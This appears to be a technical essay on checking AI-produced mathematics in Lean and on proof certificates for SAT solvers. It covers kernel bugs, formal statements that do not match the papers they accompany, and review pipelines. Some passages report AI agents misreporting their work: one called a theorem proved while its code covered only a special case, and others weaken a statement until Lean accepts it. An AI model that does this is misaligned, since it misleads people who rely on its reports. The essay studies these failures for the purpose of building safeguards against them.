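Supporters of Lean's larger kernel value its extra abilities, such as evaluating recursive functions directly, which HOL Light does through a chain of small logical steps. Others in the same discussion doubt that this convenience still justifies the kernel's extra rules now that AI has made formalisation fast.

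De Moura describes the fault as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying logic. He rejects the suggestion that Lean should restrict the programs that can send unusual definitions to the kernel. An attacker could write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so soundness can't depend on other software to block bad terms. The kernel has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process. Proof terms make this separation possible, and any number of kernels can check them.

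Of the two July faults, isolation was enough to stop the one that Hulin found, and a smaller kernel would have prevented the one behind the Collatz proof. De Moura is right that isolation is essential for checking proofs by untrusted models, and a system that checks proofs in the same process as the model's code lacks it, however small its kernel is. But Paulson's criticism still holds, because every rule in the kernel could contain a fault that isolation can't stop. A system with a small kernel that can also export its proofs, as some LCF systems can, would have both advantages.

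### How far verified kernels have come

The most thorough way to guard against kernel faults is to prove the kernel correct, as people have done for several SAT proof checkers. The proof is much harder for Lean because its kernel has to handle types, recursive definitions and evaluation, whereas a SAT checker applies only a few simple rules.

Lean4lean, the main attempt to verify a Lean checker, includes the checker, a formal description of Lean's logic, and a proof in progress that the checker follows it. *Lean4Lean* (2026), the summary of a talk given in January, acknowledged that nobody had yet formalised the proof that the logic is sound. In August, the consistency proof still did not cover the types involved in the Collatz fault. De Moura argues that trying to finish that part would have uncovered the fault. This is plausible, because the proof would have failed at the missing check.

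The lean4lean checker already works well in practice. In the arena's tests, it rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also seven of the 150 valid ones. Rejecting valid proofs is inconvenient but doesn't make a checker unsound. Lean4lean took about 20% longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

A finished proof would still rest on assumptions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a consistency proof for the whole logic must assume something stronger. The verified checker would also need a correct compiler and runtime. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a test in which a Claude agent ran a compression program written in Lean more than 105 million times in search of memory errors. The agent found none in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime that affected every version of Lean released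 up to then.

Lean 4.34.0 requires a newer release of GMP, the library it uses for large numbers, because bugs in older releases could make Lean unsound in rare cases. Since lean4lean is written in Lean, even a full proof of its correctness would not protect it from faults in Lean's runtime. Nanoda doesn't use that runtime, so it would still be useful as a second check if lean4lean had such a proof.

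## Whether the proved statement is the intended one

Even a flawless kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard gives an example on Xena of a Lean definition named FermatsLastTheorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the definition, but it isn't Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

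This slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, and a serious attempt would soon expose the problem. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone repairs the example by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but types "a < 0" instead of "a > 0". No natural number is below 0, so the new statement is vacuously true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it under the name FermatsLastTheorem.

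### Lean code that proves less than the paper

Buzzard looked for such mismatches in the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code, he counts around 38, or 13%, whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement" but not the headline result.

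OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were complete. But a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" will easily assume that the code covers all its main theorems. Similar problems occur outside the 38 papers. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the release's formal versions diverge from the written ones "in subtle or significant ways".

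A formal proof can also cover a paper's main result but not its other claims. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers and a Lean proof against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof's central theorem, according to a separate build report described in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). That theorem covers one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers have only the papers as evidence for that.

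Authors can easily prevent such confusion. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that pairs each formalised statement with its Lean version and notes any differences. For example, one formal definition requires every point of a graph to have at least 7 neighbours, while the paper requires only 5. The paper adds that every point has more than 7 in all the graphs it uses, so the difference doesn't matter.

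### Definitions behind a short statement

A one-line statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Mathlib's definitions have had careful human review, but the library doesn't yet contain everything modern mathematics needs. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, even though it includes no proof.

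Another of Buzzard's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean. The theorem is that every such group belongs to a known family or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

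This is good evidence against some errors but not others. If a mistyped definition had removed a sporadic group from the list, the theorem would have been false and the proof would have failed. But if an error had added groups to the list, "every finite simple group is on the list" would still be true, and Lean would still accept the proof. A separate proof that every group on the list is simple would catch many errors of the second type.

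Mathlib's conventions can also change the meaning of a literal translation. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib supplies default values where mathematicians leave an expression undefined. For example, a matrix that has no inverse gets the zero matrix as its "inverse". *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a textbook statement that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A language model translated the statement almost word for word, but the Lean version is false because the set containing only the zero matrix is closed under both operations and does not contain the identity.

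Disputes about definitions can be hard to settle even with Lean. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to Connes' rigidity conjecture, which says that a certain algebra built from a group determines the group if the group has two special properties. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关* (梦晨, 2026) reports that J. L. Nielsen traced the 37,000 lines of Lean code and objected that one of the groups in the counterexample has neither property. Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and they compiled.

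Unless Lean is unsound, two proofs it accepts can't contradict each other, so the two sides must have formalised different groups or different properties. A critic's formal proof therefore needs the same scrutiny as the original. In this case, the objection seems to have been mistaken. In *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) accepts that OpenAI's construction produces infinitely many such groups, and also disproves the conjecture.

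### The Navier–Stokes theorem and the Navier–Stokes paper

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* with a simple case in which they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong and gives −1 at x = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, so the theorem is proved even though the user's own proof is still wrong.

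They found similar differences in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. One lemma takes a smooth function F of two periodic variables and solves an equation that amounts to undoing a derivative in a fixed direction. Write N⁻¹F for the solution and ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that any derivative of G reaches, up to order r. The two versions are

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

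where C and K don't depend on F. The paper therefore needs four more derivatives of F than it controls in the solution, and the Lean proof needs five. The Lean version is weaker because it requires more information about F.

The difference comes from the proofs, which both split F into waves of different frequencies k. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by up to |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves terms of size 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of such terms is finite whenever the exponent exceeds 2, so the paper's version appears to be correct. The Lean proof uses an existing lemma that leaves terms of size 1/|k|⁴ and requires one more bounded derivative of F.

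The extra derivative does not harm the final theorem, because F has derivatives of every order and Lean has checked that the rest of the formal proof works with the weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues also found that the Lean proof uses a different argument to bound the effect of pressure and reaches a different result. It is hard to say which version of this bound is stronger.

This supports the narrow conclusion Bastounis and colleagues draw, that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct but doesn't validate the written proof. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The formal statement also matches the problem. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code proves that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and forces for which no smooth solution (or, when the fluid fills all of space, no smooth solution with bounded energy) lasts forever.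 This establishes two of the alternatives in the official prize problem description.

A mathematician can therefore rely on the theorem but can't cite the Lean code as a check of a particular lemma in the paper. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the solution is correct, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The written version still needs referees because other researchers will want to reuse the proof's methods.

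### What the computability result rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much broader claim, that faithful translation into a formal language by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, p, it defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

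has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The book then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is trivial if N exists and meaningless otherwise. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, N doesn't exist, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. But Mathlib defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so a careless translation sets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

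Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns, no program can determine for every polynomial whether N exists, even with an oracle that reveals which programs halt. The question gets harder without limit as the definitions get more complicated.

The mathematics is sound, but its practical consequences are smaller than the slogan implies. The result applies to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a correct verdict that none exists. A translator that may reply "don't know" gives up completeness but can stay sound, like every program that searches for proofs. It can also write the hidden assumption into the statement, as in "if N exists, then …", which Lean can check without anyone deciding whether N exists. Human translators face the same limit. The theorem does not establish how often translations of ordinary mathematics go wrong,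 which has to be measured.

In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, could not find one of these without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI models.

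### Gaps in a software specification

A software specification can leave out whole parts of a program. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. By itself, this theorem does not rule out a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged. It also does not cover files that an attacker has built by hand.

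kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives details of the faults that turned up in the 105 million test runs mentioned earlier. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. This code trusts the size written in the file's header. A file of only 156 bytes can claim to contain several exabytes, and the program then asks for that much memory and crashes. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service. The ordinary unzip program compares the claimed size with the actual file first.

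The other fault was a memory error in Lean's runtime. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime adds 24 to n, but a 64-bit computer's arithmetic starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, and the program can read far more data into that space than fits.

Trying to prove a limit on how much memory the archive reader may request would have exposed the crash. But no theorem about lean-zip could have exposed the memory error, because that error is in the runtime, which is part of the trusted base.

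### How often translations go wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured errors in translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and access to Lean, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% counted as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that real errors accounted for 23.8 points of this 29.5-point difference.

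Lean's error messages were partly responsible. Access to them raised the share of valid translations by 49 points, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the test of meaning. A model that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it may remove the content. A high number of steps is a useful warning sign, since 83% of translations passed the judges when agents with this access finished in one or two steps, compared with under 12% when they took 19 or more.

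Newer models do better. In a single attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced translations that GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's own. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 valid translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and found only four real errors, though some of the translations Opus 5.5 reviewed were its own. Most of the other rejections were GPT-5.2's mistakes, and others involved faulty or ambiguous textbook statements.

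This pattern is what one should expect as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones:

| Translations that are wrong | Rejected translations that are wrong | Accepted translations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |

With a good translator, most alarms are false, which tempts people to ignore them. Zhang and colleagues did not review the new models' accepted translations, so the models could have made more errors than the four counted. Textbook statements are also much easier to translate than a theorem that needs thousands of lines of new definitions.

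### Ways to test a statement

The simplest protection is for people to write the statement themselves, using definitions that others have already checked. The public benchmark lean-eval follows this approach. According to Lean's leaderboard page, the benchmark's problems go through careful review and mostly need only existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additions. For disputed proofs, a contributor in the Zulip Chat Archive recommends a challenge file that imports nothing outside Mathlib, because it gives everyone a clear target.

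People make mistakes too. 梦晨 mentions an audit of five common Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including false statements and theorems that hold vacuously. In Zhang and colleagues' main sample, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 76–91% of the translations. The two-model test agreed with the human majority on 54 of 59 translations (91.5%). It accepted 46, two of which the majority considered unfaithful. An automatic judge can be about as consistent as a human reviewer, but one error in 23 accepted translations is too many for an important theorem.

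Trying to refute a statement takes little compute and exposes errors that make the statement false. A search for small counterexamples would quickly find the zeros in Buzzard's example and the zero matrix in the textbook one. Such a search can't detect a statement that is true but weaker than intended, such as a corollary in place of the main theorem.

Sanity lemmas help detect statements that are true for the wrong reason. If a theorem covers all objects with certain properties, somebody should prove that at least one such object exists. Otherwise the theorem may be true only because there are no such objects, like the version of Fermat's Last Theorem with "a < 0". A proof that the smallest sporadic group has the expected 7,920 elements would be a good test of its definition. These lemmas can reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

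Independent translation can catch slips that nobody thought to look for. Two people or models translate the same text separately, and a prover then tries to derive each version from the other. Once both versions have been proved, each trivially implies the other, so Zhang and colleagues used a method that checks that each derivation uses the other statement. It confirmed that 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations were equivalent. The other 70 may also be equivalent, because the search for a derivation was limited. Agreement is weaker evidence if both translators are likely to misread the text in the same way, for example by forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0.

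### Separate writers and reviewers

An agent that has to prove a statement it wrote has a reason to make the statement easier to prove. *LeanMarathon* (2026) therefore assigns review of the target statements to an agent that can't edit files. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system for formalising the literature on finite simple groups, also subjects its statements to an independent review of their meaning.

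She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, describe a more complete arrangement for checking the proofs in statistics papers:

1. An agent translates a result into Lean and divides the paper's own proof into steps.
2. Before anyone tries to prove it, another agent compares the conditions, the order of the quantifiers and the constants with the printed text.
3. The system records a fingerprint of the approved statement, a short code that changes if anyone edits it.
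4. A third agent proves the steps along the paper's route and reports any step that fails, instead of replacing it with a different argument.
5. An auditor recompiles everything and compares the fingerprints.

The fourth step addresses the complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof by testing the written argument as well as the theorem. She and Wang tried KAPPA on three published papers, using versions that still contained an error the authors later corrected. KAPPA found all three errors at the steps identified in the corrections. It also reported nine other problems, including two theorems that are false as stated. She and Wang confirmed all nine by hand.

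She and Wang also ran the same language model on the papers as a single agent with Lean. This agent also found the published errors, but it classified 20 of the 23 results correctly, while KAPPA classified all 23 correctly. For six results, the agent gave no Lean evidence, relied on an assumption it had not mentioned, or proved a narrower statement than the paper's. For example, it reported one theorem as proved, but its code covered only the case p < q, and its summary did not mention the restriction. She and Wang had to read every file to find such gaps.

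KAPPA's reviewers rejected one translation partly because it assumed something false, which would have made the main theorem vacuous. But Meta's project also used AI reviewers, and She and Wang say that their 42 results from seven papers are too few to estimate an error rate. KAPPA's reports therefore list each main formal statement with its place in the paper, so that a person can repeat the comparison.

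## Problems without a short or affordable certificate

A sound system may have to answer "unknown" even when the formal statement is the intended one and the checker is correct. The certificate may be too long to write down, too slow to check, or impossible to express in any format the checker accepts.

### Pigeonhole formulas

Suppose n + 1 pigeons must fit into n holes, at most one per hole. The SAT formula for this has a variable for each pigeon-hole pair, which is true if that pigeon sits in that hole. For each pigeon, a clause requires it to sit in some hole. For each hole and each pair of pigeons, a clause forbids both from sitting there. The formula is obviously unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of this is exponentially long in n.

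No branching model can get a CDCL solver past this limit if the solver reasons only by resolution. Analysing a conflict takes at most one resolution step per variable, so a run that learns k clauses about v variables amounts to a resolution proof of at most roughly k × v steps. Even the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n, while v is only n(n + 1), so k must grow exponentially whichever proof the model leads the solver to find.

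The proof is short with linear inequalities, where true is 1 and false is 0. The variables for each of the n + 1 pigeons add up to at least 1, so the total over all variables is at least n + 1. But the variables for each of the n holes add up to at most 1, so the total is at most n, which is a contradiction.

The formula contains only clauses about pairs of pigeons, so the proof must first derive the inequality for a whole hole. If a, b and c are the variables of three pigeons for one hole, the clauses give

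a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1.

Adding the inequalities a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1 gives 2(a + b + c) ≤ 3, so a + b + c is at most 1.5 and, being a whole number, at most 1. Adding the other pigeons one at a time extends this bound to all the pigeons that could go in the hole. The full proof uses about n³/2 pair clauses.

This kind of reasoning, called cutting planes, uses the same rounding as cuts in integer programming. It solves pigeonhole formulas in polynomial time (Pseudo-Boolean Competition, 2026), but some other formulas have only exponentially long cutting-planes proofs.

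A SAT solver can also find shorter proofs by introducing new variables, which DRAT proofs allow. Either method requires changing how the solver reasons, not just how it branches. Green and colleagues' coding agent wrote a program for rook formulas that did this by counting rooks. A model that rewrites a solver can therefore achieve gains that no branching model can, which is a good reason to accept riskier code if a checker tests the solver's proofs.

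### Lemmas that a proof can reuse

The mutilated chessboard is another problem whose resolution proofs are all exponentially long. The task is to cover an n × n board with dominoes after removing two opposite corners. For even n this is impossible, because the missing squares have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) report in *Apply All, Prove Once* that the solver Kissat produced a proof with over 65 million clauses for n = 20. Their own proofs, which introduce variables for counting modulo 3, stay below a million clauses up to n = 140.

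Such proofs repeat one argument many times with different variables, because DRAT has no lemmas with parameters. Bryant and colleagues add these lemmas in a new format, DRATL. A program called the elaborator then translates the file into ordinary DRAT. It introduces new variables for the parameters, links them to every place where the proof applies the lemma, and writes out the lemma's proof only once. Existing verified checkers can test the result, so a bug in the elaborator can't lead to a false answer.

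One of their examples is proving that ten colours are not enough to colour a 10 × 10 board so that any two squares a queen's move apart differ. CaDiCaL did not prove this within an hour. One lemma, applied to the ten rows, ten columns and two long diagonals, shows that each of them must use all ten colours. With these facts added, CaDiCaL finished in 12.5 seconds, and checking the whole proof took 11 seconds.

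A short proof can still be slow to check. With lemmas, the chessboard proofs stay below a million clauses up to n = 384, but beyond n = 420 the checker drat-trim takes more than 30,000 seconds. People also had to find the lemmas. Bryant and colleagues suggest that solvers could look for repeated patterns themselves. A learned model could also propose lemmas.

### Proofs with inequalities

VeriPB is a proof system and checker for pseudo-Boolean constraints (linear inequalities over 0/1 variables). Clauses are a special case of these constraints. For example, "x or not y" becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1. A VeriPB proof can add inequalities, multiply them by positive numbers, divide and round, and use the RUP test from SAT proofs. It can therefore express both clause learning and the pigeonhole argument.

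It also covers MaxSAT, the problem of finding a solution of a formula with the lowest cost. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving*, give an example with the cost 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ + 6x₄. The solver has found a solution of cost 7, so it now looks for a cost of at most 6. It has set y₁ and y₂ to true, and it discovers that y₁ forces x₁ or x₂ to be true and that y₂ forces x₃ or x₄ to be true:

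(1 − y₁) + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1

(1 − y₂) + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1

Three times the first inequality plus five times the second gives

3(1 − y₁) + 5(1 − y₂) + 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ + 5x₄ ≥ 8.

The cost limit implies that 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ + 5x₄ ≤ 6. This leaves 3(1 − y₁) + 5(1 − y₂) ≥ 2, so y₁ and y₂ can't both be true. The proof therefore justifies the solver in abandoning this part of the search.

Symmetry breaking needs a further rule. If the holes are interchangeable, a solver can add the constraint that pigeon 1 sits in hole 1. This constraint doesn't follow from the formula, but any solution can be relabelled to satisfy it. The dominance rule in *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) permits such a constraint if the proof shows how to turn any solution that violates it into another whose objective value is no worse and which comes earlier in a fixed order. There are finitely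 many solutions, so repeating this step must eventually produce one that satisfies the constraint. The proof mostly doesn't depend on how the solver found the symmetry, so a trained model could suggest it.

Constraint solvers use conditions such as "these variables all take different values". If four variables must all differ but have only three possible values, the pigeonhole argument proves the contradiction in a few lines. VeriPB can express this kind of reasoning if the proof represents each choice of value with a 0/1 variable. For extra assurance, VeriPB can rewrite a proof in a simpler format for CakePB, a formally verified checker (SAT Competition guide). *PBLean* (2026) instead turns VeriPB proofs into Lean theorems. Its largest proof, about 63,000 lines long, took about 3.5 minutes.

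Writing these proofs takes much less time than checking them. Vandesande and colleagues added proof logging to a leading MaxSAT solver that had solved 701 problems within an hour each. With logging, it solved all but six of them. The median slowdown was 19%, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.6 times as long. VeriPB checked only 485 of the 695 proofs within its limits of ten hours and 64 gigabytes. The median check took 43 times as long as solving the problem, which Vandesande and colleagues consider too slow for practical use. They had not optimised the proofs for checking and expect hints like those in LRAT to help.

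### How a poor heuristic lengthens the certificate

A CDCL solver logs about one clause per conflict, so a heuristic that causes more conflicts produces a longer proof. SAT-ACT cut conflicts by 42% on SR formulas, which should shrink its proofs by a similar amount. In branch and bound, a VIPR certificate must justify a bound for every part of the search tree. On the MIPLIB problems where Butkeraites's network needed about 2.5 times as many nodes as SCIP's default rule, the certificate would be roughly 2.5 times as long.

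The largest example is a problem about colouring the numbers from 1 to 161 with five colours so that no equation a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proves that this is impossible. Test runs suggested that an earlier heuristic for splitting the problem would need many decades of processor time. A new heuristic, which favours progress on the clauses that require each number to have a colour, reduced this to 14 years. The compressed LRAT proof still takes 2.18 petabytes. It took 20.5 processor years to produce from the solver's output and 15.6 to check. The earlier heuristic would probably have made these figures several times larger.

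### Record proofs and time limits

A small certificate can leave most of the computation to the person who checks it. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that however the positive whole numbers are split into two groups, one group contains numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². The proof is almost 200 terabytes long, but they published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild it. Rebuilding it takes about 13,000 core-hours and checking it another 16,000, according to *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026).

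The 2025 SAT Competition allowed 5,000 seconds for solving each problem and 45,000 for checking the proof, and counted a problem as unsolved if the check ran out of time. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* that checking takes roughly as long as solving, and much less time with LRAT. Some checks crashed because the machines had too little memory for big proofs.

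*The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the previous year's checkers found no wrong certificates but timed out 44 times. The solvers got no credit for those 44 answers, though most were probably correct.

Requiring certificates can change which solver wins a competition. In the certified optimisation track of the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, solvers could write proofs of up to 100 gigabytes, and checkers had five hours for each proof. One version of the solver RoundingSat came first with 319 answers, ahead of another version with 318. When only answers with a verified certificate were counted, the second version won with 317 and the first fell to 308.

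Parallel solvers can avoid storing huge proofs by checking each clause while they run. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces the first formally verified checker of this kind for solvers that share clauses across many machines. It adds less than 20% to the running time compared with an unverified checker.

### Answers with partial certificates

Some certificates establish less than users want to know. *An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3,3,3,3)* (Tatarevic, 2026) proves that if every pair of 60 points is joined by a line in one of four colours, some triangle has all its sides in one colour. Lean has checked the argument that reduces this to 296,081 SAT formulas, but the Lean theorem assumes that the formulas are unsatisfiable. Kissat and CaDiCaL refuted every formula. This is good evidence, but the two solvers share developers and might share a bug.

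The missing proofs would probably take a manageable amount of computing time. Kissat took 872 processor hours to solve the formulas. If proofs took as much time relative to solving as they did for Schur number five, producing and checking them would take about 2,200 hours, compared with the 1,536 that the second solver used.

A partial certificate can also depend on trusted clauses. *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (2025) combines a SAT solver with algebra software that supplies extra clauses. A modified drat-trim accepts these clauses without proof, so its result depends on checking them separately.

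Other tasks need different certificates:

| Task | Certificate | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| SMT, "unsatisfiable" | Proof with steps for each theory | The input is contradictory, if the proof also covers the solver's preprocessing |
| Exact counting of solutions | Rewritten formula with a proof that it is equivalent | The exact number of solutions |
| Approximate counting | Record of the calculation and its random choices | The program followed its method, so the estimate is probably close if the choices were random |
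| Quantified formula, "true" | Rule for choosing the "there is" variables | The rule works for all values of the "for every" variables |

For SMT, the overhead of certification can be reasonable when the proof format covers the theories used. Philipp found that certifying z3's answers to Verus took about as long as Verus's own verification of the same code. But many solvers can't yet produce proofs for all the theories they support.

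A list of solutions proves only that a formula has at least that many. To prove an exact count, the program rewrites the formula so that counting becomes simple arithmetic. For "(x or y) and (not x or z)", it splits on x. If x is true, z must be true and y can be either true or false, which gives two solutions. If x is false, y must be true and z can be either, which gives two more. The certificate must show that the rewritten formula has exactly the same solutions as the original. *count-catcher* (2026) turns such certificates into Lean theorems, and its check was faster than an earlier verified checker on every formula in the comparison.

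An approximate counter might add ten random conditions, each of which removes about half of the solutions. If 12 solutions remain, it estimates 12 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288. A checker can confirm the 12, but no record of the run can show that the conditions were random. Selecting the conditions isn't a choice point, because it affects correctness. A learned model must not do it, since it could pick conditions that give a misleading estimate.

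An example of a quantified formula is "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of them is true". The rule "y is the opposite of x" certifies it. To check such a rule, we must show that no values of the "for every" variables make it fail, which is another SAT problem with its own proof. With 50 of these variables, a rule written as a table would have 2⁵⁰ rows. Most theorists believe that some true quantified formulas have no short certificate of any kind.

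Certificates can also fail to cover an earlier translation step. Users of some solvers describe a problem in a high-level language, and a program called a grounder expands it into the solver's input. In *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) point out that proofs have covered only what happens after this step. Their grounder, which handles a restricted logical language, writes a certificate for the expansion itself.

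### What "unknown" means

A system that answers only when it has a checked certificate makes no false claims, but the cases it leaves open are not a random sample. Suppose a verifier proves 900 of 1,000 programs safe and returns "unknown" for the other 100, of which 30 are faulty. A user who reads "unknown" as "safe" classifies 97% of the programs correctly but misses all 30 faulty ones. If a better heuristic lets the verifier prove 50 more programs safe, the share of faulty programs among the unknowns rises from 30% to 60%. An "unknown" is therefore more cause for concern when it comes from a strong verifier than from a weak one.

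Training can make the selection worse. SAT-ACT gets no preference from a comparison in which neither run finishes, so it learns least from the hardest formulas, where users may need the most help. Requiring certificates can have a similar effect by excluding techniques that might solve these formulas. The SAT Competition has a separate Experimental track for solvers that use techniques no certificate format supports yet.

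An attacker can deliberately make a verifier return "unknown" by adding a disguised pigeonhole problem to a faulty program, so that the verifier runs out of time before it finds the fault. The attack works only if the user accepts unproved programs, which proof-carrying code does not allow.

For less critical uses, people can give the unsolved cases more time, try another solver or inspect them by hand. A second solver can settle some of them. For example, CaDiCaL with SAT-ACT and CaDiCaL without it each solved competition formulas that the other did not. Developers who advertise that their system never returns a wrong answer should publish how often it returns "unknown", and on which kinds of problem.
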